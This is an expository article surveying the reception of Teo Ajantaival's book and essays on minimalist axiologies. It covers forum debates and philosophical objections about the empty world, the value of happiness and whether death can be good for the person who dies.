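# Reception and Criticism of Teo Ajantaival's Defense of Minimalist Axiologies

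## What Ajantaival defends and who has responded

Minimalist axiologies are theories of value on which the world can get better only by containing less of something bad. On one such theory, suffering is bad, and happiness and beauty add no positive value to weigh against it. Teo Ajantaival, a researcher at the nonprofit Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), gave these theories their common name and defended them in six essays between 2021 and 2023. The essays became a book, *Minimalist Axiologies: Alternatives to 'Good Minus Bad' Views of Value*, in 2024.

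Minimalist axiologies are much older than their name. Ajantaival (2024) finds them in Buddhist and Epicurean thought and in Schopenhauer, and notes that people used to call them "purely negative" or "purely suffering-focused" views. Most of the public response to his version has come from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited time and money.

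### The terms

An axiology is a theory of what makes outcomes better or worse. A simple one ranks worlds by the pleasure in each minus the pain, which assumes that enough good can make up for any amount of bad. Ajantaival calls theories that accept this assumption "offsetting views". Under classical utilitarianism, for instance, a life that includes a century of agony can still be good if it also includes enough bliss.

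In a minimalist axiology, there are no goods that could offset bads. One example is tranquilism, a theory of wellbeing that Lukas Gloor proposed in 2017. Under this theory, an experience is bad for someone to the degree that they crave a change in it, and a state free of craving is as good as a state can be, however little pleasure it contains.

Someone can reject the offsetting assumption without being a minimalist. They could think that happiness is good in itself but deny that it compensates for suffering. Ajantaival lists this position among those that reject offsetting, citing the philosopher Clark Wolf. An argument against offsetting is therefore not enough to establish minimalism, which also makes the stronger claim that nothing is good in itself.

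The relevant kind is independent value, the value a thing has in itself, apart from its effects. Most hedonists would say that a pleasant afternoon has independent value even if it leads to nothing else. Relational value is the value a thing has through its effects on something else, which for a minimalist means through reducing bads. For example, the same afternoon may restore a tired nurse, who then looks after her patients better. Philosophers usually call this "instrumental" value, but Ajantaival avoids the word because it makes the value sound slight, as if the thing were merely a tool.

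Philosophers test claims about independent value by imagining an isolated life that has no effects on anyone else, such as one spent entirely inside a machine that supplies pleasant experiences. Ajantaival suggests an even simpler case, asking how good it could be to create a sealed black box that never affected anything outside it. On a minimalist view, the box cannot be good at all, whatever is inside. He thinks many people are put off by minimalism because they fail to imagine the isolation properly and still value the life partly for what it does for others.

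Ajantaival uses this point to answer an older objection to Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, a minimalist theory on which frustrated preferences are what is bad. Years before Ajantaival wrote, Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg and Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that, on Fehige's theory, one year with every preference satisfied has higher welfare than a hundred years with all but one satisfied. Ajantaival answers that this ranking need not be counterintuitive for lives in complete isolation, and that in the actual world the longer life could be worth far more because of what the person does in it. His answer will help readers whose discomfort was about effects on other people, but it will do little for anyone who thinks the hundred years are good for the person living them.

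The remaining terms mark divisions among minimalists that also exist among offsetting views. Experientialist views hold that only conscious experiences affect a being's wellbeing, so a betrayal does not make a man's life worse if he never discovers it and it never changes how anything feels to him. Tranquilism is experientialist, but antifrustrationism is not. Under antifrustrationism, an early death can be bad for the person who dies because it leaves preferences frustrated.

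On a lexical view, some bads (or goods) outweigh any amount of certain lesser ones. For example, preventing one case of torture takes priority over preventing any number of mild headaches. On an Archimedean view, enough small bads (or goods) always outweigh a large one, so preventing enough mild headaches takes priority over preventing one case of torture.

### The book and its author's position

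Ajantaival opens the preface by asking whether creating other things can counterbalance suffering. He answers that it cannot, and that people who accept this lose less than they fear, since much of what they seem to value for its own sake is also valuable because it helps reduce problems. To show what follows from assuming that goods can offset suffering, he describes a "rollercoaster life", which contains long stretches of unbearable agony and many goods that relieve nobody's burden. If there are enough of these goods, the assumption implies that this life is better than a completely untroubled one. He also complains that defenders of offsetting seldom argue for the assumption directly. They tend to rely on thought experiments meant to show that the alternatives are worse, and they rarely compare the implications of the two kinds of view.

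Each of the six essays covers a different part of Ajantaival's defense. In the earliest, from May 2021, he argues that someone who cares only about reducing suffering still has strong reasons to value autonomy, cooperation and personal wellbeing. The second, *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* (2021), applies the idea of relational value to population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist and how many. Two essays from 2022 deal with the hardest theoretical cases: whether an empty world would be ideal, and whether minimalist or offsetting views have the more repugnant implications for large populations. In July 2023 he surveyed minimalist theories of wellbeing. In the last essay, from November 2023, he responds to the charge that minimalists must recommend absurd acts, such as murdering people to spare them future suffering.

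In one sentence of the preface, Ajantaival describes himself as a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, and a welfarist, for whom only the welfare of sentient beings counts in an outcome. His view is also experience-focused and gives priority to preventing unbearable suffering. He says that many minimalist views accept none of this, and that the book introduces and defends the whole family. In his account, these views share only their rejection of intrinsic positive value that could by itself counterbalance suffering elsewhere. Some are not theories about outcomes. The *Minimalist Axiologies Series* page, where CRS hosts the essays, distinguishes minimalist axiologies from minimalist moral views, which concern how to act and what kind of person to be, and include versions based on virtue, rights or care.

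Many of his replies to critics depend on this breadth. One critic of the November 2023 essay treated its minimalist versions of virtue ethics and deontology as if they rested on negative utilitarianism, the theory that one ought to minimize suffering or some other form of ill-being. Ajantaival answered that his focus was "much broader than that". He wrote that a minimalist can have moral reasons against vice or rights violations that do not depend on what anyone ends up feeling. He referred anyone interested only in the hedonistic version of negative utilitarianism to different sections, on following rules and on the difference between a moral criterion and a good way of making decisions.

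The reply accurately describes what Ajantaival had written. But his own view is consequentialist and focused on experience, so it is close to the version of minimalism that critics usually target. An objection that fails against a rights-based minimalist view may still apply to his.

### The reception

The response has been small but friendly. The figures below come from the post list on Ajantaival's forum profile, and "points" are the forum's tally of readers' votes.

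| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics | 22 May 2021 | 50 | 1 |
| Minimalist axiologies and positive lives | 13 November 2021 | 57 | 12 |
| Peacefulness, nonviolence, and experientialist minimalism | 23 May 2022 | 62 | 14 |
| Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant | 24 October 2022 | 78 | 0 |
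| Minimalist views of wellbeing | 15 July 2023 | 58 | 5 |
| Varieties of minimalist moral views: Against absurd acts | 7 November 2023 | 50 | 3 |
| New book announcement | 19 July 2024 | 61 | 8 |

The six essays drew 35 comments, 26 of them on the essays about positive lives and the empty world. The essay with the most points drew no comments. In it he makes his main comparative case, that offsetting views have worse implications in population ethics than minimalist views, so forum readers approved of that argument without discussing it in the thread. A short question he posted in February 2019, asking why people reject negative utilitarianism, received 11 comments and 16 points. The comment counts include his own replies, including three of the eight comments under the book announcement.

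Ajantaival printed two endorsements in that announcement. Clark Wolf, a philosophy professor who directs the bioethics program at Iowa State University, called the book "a badly needed corrective" to theories on which moral goods and bads simply add up. He thought that readers who "may have reservations about a thoroughgoing 'minimalist' theory of value" would also benefit from the presentation. Wolf may well be one of those readers, since the book cites him for the view that pleasure is good in itself but cannot compensate for suffering. Jonathan Leighton, executive director of the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, welcomed the book as support for giving suffering "the prominence it deserves" and said the idea that enough bliss makes extreme suffering tolerable is flawed. Both men rejected the idea that happiness easily offsets suffering before they read Ajantaival, so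 their praise is better evidence that the book states its case well than that it changes minds.

The fullest response from an ordinary reader came from a self-described non-specialist who commented on the announcement. The commenter had finished the book, found it "concise, technical and sometimes challenging", and admired how well minimalist views stand up to the repugnant conclusions, especially in their lexical forms. The commenter also thought prominent people in effective altruism had misrepresented such views and never publicly changed their positions.

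The same comment praised minimalists for being willing to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, but mistakenly took this to mean adding many bad lives in order to slightly reduce the unbearable suffering of enough others. Ajantaival replied that an Archimedean minimalist has to accept adding unbearable suffering for some in order to reduce mild discomfort for many. Suppose that a life of agony counts as a million units of badness and a mild discomfort as one. Creating the life of agony then makes the outcome better if it spares 1,000,001 people the discomfort. He added that minimalists need not accept such trades, because they can adopt a lexical view that puts unbearable suffering first. The commenter thanked him and amended their notes, and Ajantaival conceded that he had often left it abstract what the parts of his diagrams stood for. A careful and sympathetic reader had still come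 away with a milder version of the implication than the one in the book.

Another commenter asked whether "minimizing axiologies" would be a clearer name, since these are views on which less is better. Ajantaival saw advantages in both terms. He said "minimalist" has a second meaning that also fits, because such a theory can rest on fewer basic assumptions, with one kind of disvalue, such as suffering, and no positive counterpart. Classical utilitarianism arguably needs two kinds of value with opposite signs, plus a way to determine how much of one is worth how much of the other. Ajantaival considers the smaller number of assumptions a major reason to prefer a purely minimalist view to one that merely gives extra weight to suffering. He also worried that "minimizing" would sound too much like consequentialist optimizing to someone drawn to, say, a minimalist ethics of care. The commenter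 agreed that "minimizing" might not be the best word.

In the same reply, he explained why the book emphasizes the argument from economy less than he once did. He had not yet laid it out in enough detail, and many of the book's main points apply equally to minimalist views with several independent bads. The argument favors only minimalists who recognize a single bad, because someone who counts both suffering and violations of autonomy as bad in themselves must still weigh one against the other.

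Academic philosophers have taken little visible notice. Ajantaival published *Minimalist Axiologies* independently, and its CRS page carries only the Wolf and Leighton endorsements and a request for reader reviews. Web searches turn up no review in an academic journal and no journal article that cites the book, although a citation index such as Google Scholar might list some. The references that do exist come from people close to Ajantaival. Magnus Vinding's *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* mentions the wellbeing essay that Ajantaival was then writing, but Vinding is his colleague at CRS, edited the book and contributed about a dozen of its paragraphs.

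In the journal article *Exit Duty Generator*, the Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry sets out a negative utilitarianism built on two needs, the need not to suffer and the need to direct one's own life. The theory gives positive values no moral weight, which makes it minimalist, though Häyry doesn't use that name. None of the article's 56 notes mentions Ajantaival, though four of the six essays were online when it appeared in February 2023. Ajantaival does cite Häyry, and lists his theory, with its focus on unmet needs, as one of the forms a minimalist axiology can take.

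Critics of Ajantaival, and of minimalism more broadly, raise three main objections. First, happiness, friendship, knowledge and other goods seem to matter in themselves, not only because they reduce suffering. Second, if nothing good can make up for what is bad, a painless death or an empty world looks preferable to almost any life people actually lead. Third, people willingly accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, which suggests that goods can outweigh bads.

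## The objection that happiness, friendship and other goods matter in themselves

Ajantaival sought this objection before he had a name for minimalist axiologies. In February 2019 he asked *Why do you reject negative utilitarianism?* on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to rationality. He was asking about the absolute form of the view, on which only suffering matters for its own sake.

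Ajantaival's case for counting only suffering was mostly theoretical, and was an early version of the argument from economy. He argued that someone who holds this view can value pleasure, friendship and knowledge by how much suffering they prevent, which provides a "common currency" for everything. He wrote that it was therefore a straw man to say that negative utilitarians don't value life or happiness. He also invited readers to teach him to see happiness as good in itself, in case he was blind to something. He said that he enjoyed things, and that his temperament was closer to unusual cheerfulness than to an inability to feel pleasure.

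### The answers on LessWrong

Rob Bensinger replied that he rejected "only suffering ultimately matters" for roughly the same reason he would reject "only the taste of bananas ultimately matters". Both claims are simple, but neither covers everything he enjoys or wants. If his friends have more fun at action movies than at romantic comedies, he said, that is reason enough for them to watch more action movies. He agreed that preventing torture matters more, but he would not accept that the fun has no weight apart from its effects on suffering. In his view, compassion means working out everything people value and helping them get it. He thought that in 2019 this might nearly always mean relieving suffering, but only because there was so much of it.

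Ajantaival answered that suffering is a less arbitrary choice than bananas, since it is the clearest candidate for something that motivates everyone for its own sake. He argued that most other motives help people deal with suffering. Friendship helps them cope with it, science helps them predict it, and respect for autonomy saves them from guessing what is best for others. He concluded that anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism must explain what makes something valuable beyond uses like these. Bensinger replied that one could say the same about preferences, enjoyment, attention or memory, which are also involved in most of what people do. Another commenter rejected the burden of proof, saying that they cared about things other than suffering and that it was up to others to show what was wrong with that.

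Bensinger's comparison shows that the argument is incomplete. If friendship reduces suffering, it has relational value, but it may also have independent value.

A commenter who used to be a negative utilitarian had found the view impossible to live by. They could hardly enjoy anything without the nagging thought that it would be better for everyone if they learned to give it up. Part of their mind tried to suppress every desire that did not serve the cause, while another part resisted so strongly that they did little for the cause either. They concluded that they would reduce more suffering by giving up the view. Ajantaival agreed that constantly applying the theory in everyday life was psychologically unrealistic, and that negative utilitarianism might even imply that it should be rejected "in its present form". This concession does little to weaken his position, because a theory can be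 true even if thinking about it constantly is harmful.

The same commenter had a second argument, based on the idea that suffering is a conflict between parts of the mind that want different things. The commenter imagined someone with only two such parts, one that wants to see friends and one that wants to make art, which have agreed to divide the time 70 to 30. On the commenter's theory this person does not suffer, yet still wants to paint. If so, suffering is not the only thing that moves people. That is a problem for Ajantaival's 2019 argument, which inferred what matters from what motivates people, but less of a problem for a minimalist who accepts that people want many things and denies only that creating a want and then satisfying it is a gain. Another participant in the thread made a similar point, calling it "pretty silly" to think that inducing preferences just to satisfy them could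 be good.

A third critic was once drawn to negative utilitarianism because they expected the correct ethical theory to be simple enough for civilizations with different evolutionary histories to converge on it. They later compared this reasoning to ordering the simplest dish in a restaurant on the assumption that everyone is trying to order the same thing. They now preferred to follow their own values, and simplicity was only one of them.

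This critic also objected to tracing people's motives back to suffering. Suppose a woman refuses to enter an experience machine, which would give her any experiences she liked. She feels bad at the thought of learning that her goals are shallow, and this feeling causes her to refuse. An observer could say that she is avoiding a bad feeling and should therefore choose whichever option involves the least suffering. Her own explanation is that she cares about what kind of person she is, and the critic saw no reason to prefer the observer's account to hers.

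Ajantaival thought these answers were fairly representative of why people in the wider community rejected negative utilitarianism. He said he would probably stop trying to rescue its reputation by connecting it with compassion, theories of motivation and secular Buddhism. Instead, he would combine those ideas without it and see whether the result was easier to relate to or still sounded "absurd and extreme on its face". When someone asked whether he had changed his mind about the complexity of human values, he said he had learned that people would defend even tastes and hobbies as valuable in themselves, but he still gave none of these things independent positive value.

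### Goods as ways of reducing bads

By the time of his November 2021 essay on positive lives, Ajantaival relied less on claims about motivation and more on how philosophers ask people to imagine a life. He begins by arguing that "more bliss" and "less agony" can sound like the same instruction, as "head north" and "avoid south" are, but that they conflict when bliss for some people causes agony for others. A defender of an offsetting view must then say how much bliss outweighs a given amount of agony, while a minimalist needs to know only how much agony the bliss would prevent, which is a factual question.

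He then notes that diagrams in population ethics usually show a person's welfare as a bar, and suggests imagining a second bar for the person's effects on everyone else. Both bars use the same unit, so they can be added together, and the second may be much larger. For example, if a doctor goes through 100 units of hardship in her life and spares her patients 5,000, a minimalist would say her life makes the world 4,900 units better, without counting her own happiness.

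Every real life affects other lives, though philosophers use the words "all else being equal" to tell readers to ignore these effects. Ajantaival thinks readers still count them because their intuitions are adapted to a world in which people affect one another over time.

Ajantaival does not ask people to make these calculations every day. Health, close relationships and curiosity help with so many problems that it is usually more efficient to treat them as simply good, and to look for the source of their value when they conflict. He thinks looking for that source often makes them seem more valuable, since people who focus on how a friendship feels can miss most of its effects. He admits it would be suspicious if everything people cherish also turned out to be ideal for reducing suffering. He expects minimalists and their opponents to disagree most about large-scale questions, such as whether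 to settle space.

A critic commenting on that essay told Ajantaival that they saw little merit in this account. It seemed obvious to them that happiness is better than nothing, which minimalists have to deny. They found the appeal to relational value neither "emotionally satisfying" nor "intellectually credible". Even if each member of a community has a life worth living in the sense that the others would be worse off without them, the critic argued, a minimalist still has to say that the community's "rich tapestry of relationships" is worse than nothing. The critic added that almost everyone's stated and implied preferences go against a ban on trading suffering for happiness.

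To illustrate the critic's point, suppose two friends each suffer 10 units over their lives, and either would suffer 40 without the other. Each friend's existence therefore reduces total suffering from 40 to 20, which gives each life positive relational value. But total suffering would be zero if neither had existed.

Ajantaival questioned whether people would still find happiness better than nothing if they pictured completely isolated lives. He also thought offsetting views could be just as dispiriting, since classical utilitarians must regard it as a tragedy if astronomical numbers of happy people never come to exist, while minimalists see no loss in that. In any case, he wrote, people should be as careful about letting their feelings shape their theory of value as when estimating the risk of a global catastrophe.

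Many people will judge that the community in the critic's example is better than nothing, and philosophers normally use judgments of this kind as evidence when they test a theory of value. The objection therefore doesn't rest only on the theory being depressing, which would not be enough reason to reject it.

Ajantaival also replied that a community affects those outside it, including farmed animals, wild animals and future beings. If the two friends prevent more than 20 units of suffering elsewhere, the world is better because they existed. This reply works for any group with outsiders to help, but not for the world as a whole, which has no outsiders. On a minimalist view, the world's entire history, including all its friendship and love, can at best be as good as an empty world, and only if nobody ever suffered.

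The relational account answers the objection for some people. If someone imagines happiness sealed inside a machine and finds that it no longer seems to matter, they have learned that they valued it for its effects. Ajantaival can add that agony in a sealed machine still seems terrible, so isolation does not weaken every intuition equally. But he gives no evidence that most people change their minds about happiness once they imagine the isolation properly. For those who don't, he has offered a possible cause of their belief without showing that the belief is false.

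Imagining a single isolated life is also a poor way to test the value of friendship. A person who affects nobody else cannot be anyone's friend, so the thought experiment removes friendship along with its effects. A fair test would isolate a whole group of friends, as the critic in effect did. Anyone who still thinks the group's life together is worth having has a reason to reject minimalism that the relational account does not answer.

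The account can also misplace the value of saving a life. Most people who save a friend from drowning believe they have done something good for the friend. Another commenter suggested that, on minimalist views, saving someone's life is good only for its "spillovers", such as the grief it prevents and what the person goes on to do for others. Ajantaival agreed that experientialist minimalists generally think so when they consider only the person's own sake, but he warned that this is a very narrow way to look at a life.

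### One basic value or many

Ajantaival also defended a single basic value on grounds other than simplicity. In another LessWrong exchange, he argued that anyone who weighs two basic values against each other must be using a shared scale, so either one value can be translated into the other or both serve a third. He said he experienced all the goods on a long list that included knowledge, beauty, love and adventure, but did not know how to rank them without a common measure. He thought preventable suffering was the one independent motivation that everybody might accept.

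One of the replies collected in *All of Teo Ajantaival's Comments + Replies* describes a mind that makes decisions without a common currency for comparing its wants. It normally wants to play games, but it wants food when its blood sugar is low and wants to run away when it is in danger. If it is both hungry and in danger, it freezes. The mind always settles on something to do, using only what the commenter called a "hodgepodge" of processes that evolution happened to produce. The commenter thought that human minds and governments resolve many of their conflicts in much the same way.

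Ajantaival could answer that this explains how minds settle conflicts, but not how they ought to. His own inference also has a weakness. A shopper who would swap two apples for one pear has compared them, but she may still want both for their own sake. Someone can likewise decide how much pain to accept for a friendship without believing that friendship is a form of pain relief. They do have to defend the exchange rate they choose, which is a disadvantage of having several basic values. Minimalists who recognize only one bad avoid that problem, but they still have to compare brief agony with long discomfort, and one person's suffering with many people's.

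When a LessWrong user asked whether the disagreement came down to how much weight each side gave to simplicity, Ajantaival answered "Partly, yes." He added that everyone, himself included, might be out of touch with the extremes of experience, and so fail to understand how some motivations can override everything else. Bensinger had already said that he would rather make imperfect trade-offs between the things people care about than pursue a simple goal that he knew did not match human values.

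A commenter on the 2021 essay raised the question again, wondering why anyone who had stopped reducing each person to a number would still want to minimize one simple thing. The commenter said our preferences could be about the whole of life's future in all its complexity, and compared this change to caring about a sculpture's pose or theme after caring only about its center of mass.

Ajantaival replied that preferences can be about anything, but that different values ultimately reduce to one, because otherwise they could not be measured against each other. He was not claiming that people follow a single principle in practice. If someone wants more beings to exist, he argued, that unfulfilled wish should be weighed against the unmet needs those beings might have. He doubted that an aesthetic preference could ever override another being's need to avoid extreme suffering, and gave gladiator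 games as an example. The example convincingly shows that a spectator's enjoyment does not justify killing people in an arena, but almost everyone accepts that, including those who think enjoyment is good in itself.

### Moral uncertainty

Bensinger imagined a button that would destroy all life, sparing one person a momentary itch but preventing billions of people from living long, happy lives without suffering. He expected some negative utilitarians to hedge by giving other moral theories some weight, because they are unsure which is right. They might leave the button alone because another theory could be true, or to cooperate with people who believe one. Bensinger asked whether that could really be their reason, since a slightly different balance between the theories could then make it right to press the button.

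Ajantaival told another participant that he could not imagine pressing such a button because he could not imagine being certain it would work. That doubt would be sensible with a real button, but Bensinger had stipulated that everyone knew what would happen.

In the 2021 thread, Ajantaival used moral uncertainty to support giving priority to suffering. He quoted an argument that relieving suffering is more important than promoting happiness on some plausible moral views and equally important on others, such as classical utilitarianism, while no reasonable view makes it less important. On this argument, someone who is unsure which view is right should favor relieving suffering more often than a classical utilitarian would.

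Suppose a person gives equal credence to two views, one that counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness and one that counts them equally. Averaging the two gives suffering 5.5 times the weight of happiness. That is a strong priority, but enough happiness can still make up for any amount of suffering. Ajantaival said that this and his other points did not fully justify minimalism.

In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord reached a result that seems less favorable to Ajantaival, though their paper appeared before his LessWrong question and was not a response to him. They considered a person who multiplies the value of an outcome under each theory by their credence in that theory and adds up the results. As the number of lives at stake grows, this method pushes the person toward the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, or toward a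 close relative that counts only welfare above some set level. It can do so even if the person thinks these theories are unlikely to be true.

As more people are added, the stakes grow faster on some theories than on others. Take a world where everyone has a welfare of 10, and add people with a welfare of 5. The average cannot fall by more than 5 however many people are added, but the total rises by 5 with each one. With enough new people, even a 1 percent credence in the total view will outweigh a 99 percent credence in the view that only the average matters.

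A minimalist who adds up suffering is in a better position than someone who cares about the average. Suppose that each new life contains 8 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. Creating it has a value of +5 on the total view and −3 on the minimalist view. Both values grow in proportion to the number of lives, so the size of the population doesn't affect how the two views weigh against each other. Someone who divides their credence between them should create the lives only if they are more than 37.5 percent confident in the total view. This assumes that a unit of suffering counts equally in both views. If it counted twice as much in the minimalist view, the threshold would be about 54.5 percent.

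## The objection that the view favors death and an empty world

Bensinger's button is a version of the world destruction argument, an old objection to negative utilitarianism. According to this argument, supporters of the theory would have to end all life if they could do so painlessly. Ajantaival responded in his May 2022 essay by distinguishing what minimalists should think about an empty world in theory from what they should do in the real world. Commenters also asked whether an early death can be in the interest of the person who dies.

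The essay covers only consequentialist, welfarist and experientialist views, like Ajantaival's own. It also assumes that a bad moment is equally bad whatever else the life contains.

### Whether an empty world is as good as any

Rohin Shah commented that, as he read the essay, Ajantaival agreed that an empty world would be perfect and that pressing the button would always have the best outcome, and mainly argued that people perhaps shouldn't worry about this. Vinding thought this summary was unfair, and Ajantaival said that complex questions like these should not be reduced to "yes" or "no". Shah replied that the questions were not complex and gave a very short proof.

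If only bads count, the value of a world is minus the total amount of bad in it. That total cannot fall below zero, so no world can have a value above zero. An empty world contains nothing bad, so its value is zero and no world is better. Shah thought this conclusion clearly follows from minimalism, but found it hard to say whether it should put anyone off the view.

Ajantaival conceded that the literal question was simple, and said he had mostly been addressing the worries behind it. Shah amended his summary to cover only the views discussed in the essay. Vinding had also pointed out that a populated world in which nobody is ever troubled has a value of zero too. Pressing the button in that world would not improve the outcome.

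The empty world ties only with a perfect paradise that nobody could create in practice. Ajantaival describes a "near-perfect paradise" of isolated, blissful lives, as numerous as one likes, in which one being has a single moment of slight discomfort. If that moment counts as −1, the paradise is worth −1 and the empty world 0, so cessation is better. He also says that no world anyone could create in practice would be more perfect than this one, which makes the empty world better than every populated world that is practically possible. Ajantaival admitted that he felt worried about endorsing the end of the near-perfect paradise, even in theory.

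He and Vinding both stress that other minimalists can refuse to press the button. Under antifrustrationism, for example, ending the world is bad in one respect because it frustrates people's plans and their wish to go on living. But a world that has always been empty contains no frustrated preferences, so Shah's proof applies to antifrustrationism as well. Even in a populated world, the refusal depends on how much frustration each option would cause. If cessation would cause 10 units of frustration per person and continued life would cause 30, an antifrustrationist who adds up frustrations should still prefer cessation.

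*Puzzles for Everyone*, a forum post not addressed to Ajantaival, raises a similar objection to a different view, on which adding happy people to the world is neutral. The post argues that, on this view, a good enough party for those already alive could more than make up for an extinction that prevented all later generations. Its hypothetical example is Cleopatra making this choice thousands of years ago. A minimalist would not count the party as a benefit in itself, but would also see no loss in the missing happiness of later generations.

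Ajantaival suspects that people recoil from cessation partly because they favor whatever already exists, and partly because they judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. He therefore proposes a reversal test in which someone outside the world, unaffected by the choice, decides whether to create an exact copy of it from this moment on or leave nothing there. For a consequentialist, declining to create the copy has the same outcome as ending the original, so anyone who would not create it should not object to cessation.

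The test is useful against a critic who already accepts that equivalence, but many people don't. They think that nobody has a duty to create happy people and that it would be terrible to kill happy people who exist. Their answers to the two versions differ because they think existing people have claims that merely possible people lack, so the difference need not reflect a bias.

Ajantaival's other reply is that offsetting views also favor cessation in some cases. If a world's future goods and bads balance exactly, every consequentialist who counts only experience must prefer ending it to letting it continue with one added pinprick. He thinks some implications of offsetting views are much worse, and calls one of them "Intense Bliss with Hellish Cessation". A population could live forever in complete contentment but without any positive pleasure, which a classical utilitarian values at zero.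 The alternative is a world of intense bliss that ends in hell. If the bliss is worth 1,000,001 units and the hell −1,000,000, the classical utilitarian must choose the bliss and the hell.

That is an unappealing result for classical utilitarianism, but the example depends on the contented lives having no positive value. Someone who believes friendship, knowledge or tranquility is good in itself would have to imagine the contented population without any of these. Otherwise, they could value its endless future highly and choose it.

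One can also reject both the hell and the empty world. In *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?*, the Center for Reducing Suffering notes that many people who prioritize reducing suffering still regard happiness as a good worth promoting. If they hold that happiness can outweigh slight discomfort but never agony, they can choose the near-perfect paradise over an empty world and still refuse the bliss that ends in hell. But they then have to say where discomfort becomes agony, which is difficult.

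### The exchange with Richard Chappell

The sharpest public dispute about the empty world took place in the forum comments on *Buddhism and Utilitarianism*, a guest essay for utilitarianism.net, an introductory website that the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell helps edit. According to the essay, someone who believed that there were no independent goods would not necessarily have most reason to end their own life, since an altruist could stay alive to relieve the suffering of others. But the essay added that "we should reject" the belief that there are no independent goods.

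Ajantaival agreed that such a life could be worth living for its effects on others. He wrote that if he knew his own life was hopelessly increasing suffering, this would seem a strong reason not to live it, "regardless of what I get to experience". He asked why the essay rejected the view so firmly, given that offsetting views have implications he finds no less horrific than not creating an imperfect world. He also asked people to allow for bias before dismissing a theory because of a thought experiment.

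Chappell said he was concerned by how many upvotes this comment had received. He called it "extremely misleading" because it sounded to him as if the essay's author favored causing more suffering for personal gain. The author had rejected only the claim that nothing is positively good. To show how extreme that claim is, Chappell described a blissful, isolated world in which one person once stubs a toe. Everyone there would be extremely happy to be alive, and readers could add knowledge, achievement and friendship. He argued that if there are no positive goods, it would be wrong to let this world exist, a conclusion he said "pretty much every expert in moral philosophy" rejects.

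He also denied that the two sides had equally horrific implications. In his professional opinion, the view that there are no positive goods lacks basic justification, while its rivals have it, even those with troubling implications. As an editor, he was more worried about a "crazy person" acting on this view than on its rivals, because a classical utilitarian could justify mass murder only by creating something good enough to replace the dead, which is much harder than killing. He said he did not want a back-and-forth and was writing mainly for third parties.

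One reader downvoted the reply for its aggressive language and appeal to authority, and asked for the experts' reasons. Chappell answered that a comment written in good faith can still mislead people and that he had made no claims about Ajantaival's motives. He added that many readers would find it helpful to know what the experts think.

Ajantaival then responded point by point. The words Chappell had cut from the beginning and end of the quoted sentence made it clear that Ajantaival was discussing impartial theories. Ajantaival had no reason to doubt the author's impartiality, though he admitted that his phrase "this view" was ambiguous. He defended his literal use of "increasing suffering" because, on Chappell's usage, an outcome with any amount of torture might not count as increasing suffering if it also contained enough bliss.

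He objected that Chappell inferred from the case of a stubbed toe that happiness can outweigh torture. Quoting another commenter, he said that some people start from the judgment that mild suffering is acceptable for the sake of great bliss and extend it to torture, while others find that conclusion about torture absurd and decide that the mild case was never as obvious as it looked.

Ajantaival also thought that biases about existing worlds could distort the experts' judgments, as could the fact that they live in the world whose end they are asked to assess. He noted that Chappell at one point wrote of whether to "allow" the blissful world to exist, as if it were already there. But Chappell had introduced the case as a choice about bringing a world into existence, and nobody making the choice lives in it. The reversal test calls for this kind of case, so a preference for existing things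 cannot easily explain why most people would create the world.

Ajantaival defended not creating a blissful world by citing the Asymmetry, the widely held view that there is a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones for their own sake. The Asymmetry implies that creating such a world is not required, but this supports only part of his position. Many who accept the Asymmetry would say that creating a happy person who once stubs a toe is neutral, whereas an experientialist minimalist has to say that it makes things worse.

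Chappell's appeal to the experts was also too sweeping. *Point-by-Point Critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, lists several philosophers whose views are negative utilitarian or close to it, including J. W. N. Watkins, Thomas Metzinger, Ingemar Hedenius, Joseph Mendola and Clark Wolf. Yet some of them could agree with Chappell about the stubbed toe. Hedenius held only that some sufferings cannot be counterbalanced, and Wolf thinks pleasure is good in itself. The list shows that philosophers have taken the priority of suffering seriously, but it does not show that many would refuse to create the blissful world.

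### Whether death can be good for the victim

In the thread under the May 2022 essay, David Mathers set aside what anyone ought to do and considered only the interests of a murder victim. He asked whether, if wellbeing is only freedom from bad experiences, a painless murder is always good for the person killed, and whether a painful one is good too if it hurts less than the rest of the victim's life would have. He gave the example of young children shot by the Nazis, and found it repugnant to think that the killers had probably done those children a favor. Even if the killing was wrong for other reasons, he said, the children would no longer seem to be the ones who were wronged.

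Vinding replied that an experientialist minimalist could judge each experience in light of the whole life. Years of painful work toward a goal might be worse if the person never reaches it, so an early death could make earlier suffering worse. He was not sure how plausible this was, and Ajantaival amended the essay to say that he was setting such views aside. Such views would help little with Mathers's example, since young children have few long struggles that death could make worse.

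Vinding also pointed out that philosophers have defended the Epicurean view that death cannot be bad for the person who dies. Another commenter answered that saying death is not bad for someone is very different from saying that it is good for them and that survival is bad. The commenter adapted Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, arguing that a bystander would seem "deranged" if they didn't rescue the child because the child's normal life would contain more suffering than drowning.

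Vinding thought "good" was the wrong word. Death has no value in itself on these views, he wrote, and at most it leaves a life less bad than it would have been. He compared it to euthanizing a moose hit by a car, which people may call good only because the animal would otherwise have died more painfully.

Calling death "less bad" rather than "good" does not change the ranking. Suppose drowning would involve 5 units of suffering and the rest of the child's life 50. Dying is then 45 units better for the child than being rescued, and this is the comparison Mathers was asking about. The moose example also shows why the ranking is troubling. People accept euthanasia for the moose because it is badly injured, but on experientialist minimalism the same reasoning applies to any healthy child whose future contains more suffering than a quick death would.

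Epicurus's claim that being dead cannot be bad for someone does not answer this objection either. Even if he is right, death may still be no better than a pleasant life, whereas an experientialist minimalist holds that a painless death is better for the person than a pleasant life with one headache in it.

Minimalists who think that more than experience matters have a better answer to this objection. Vinding has described minimalist views on which premature death itself makes a life go worse. On such views, as on antifrustrationism, murder can be bad for the victim even if the victim feels nothing.

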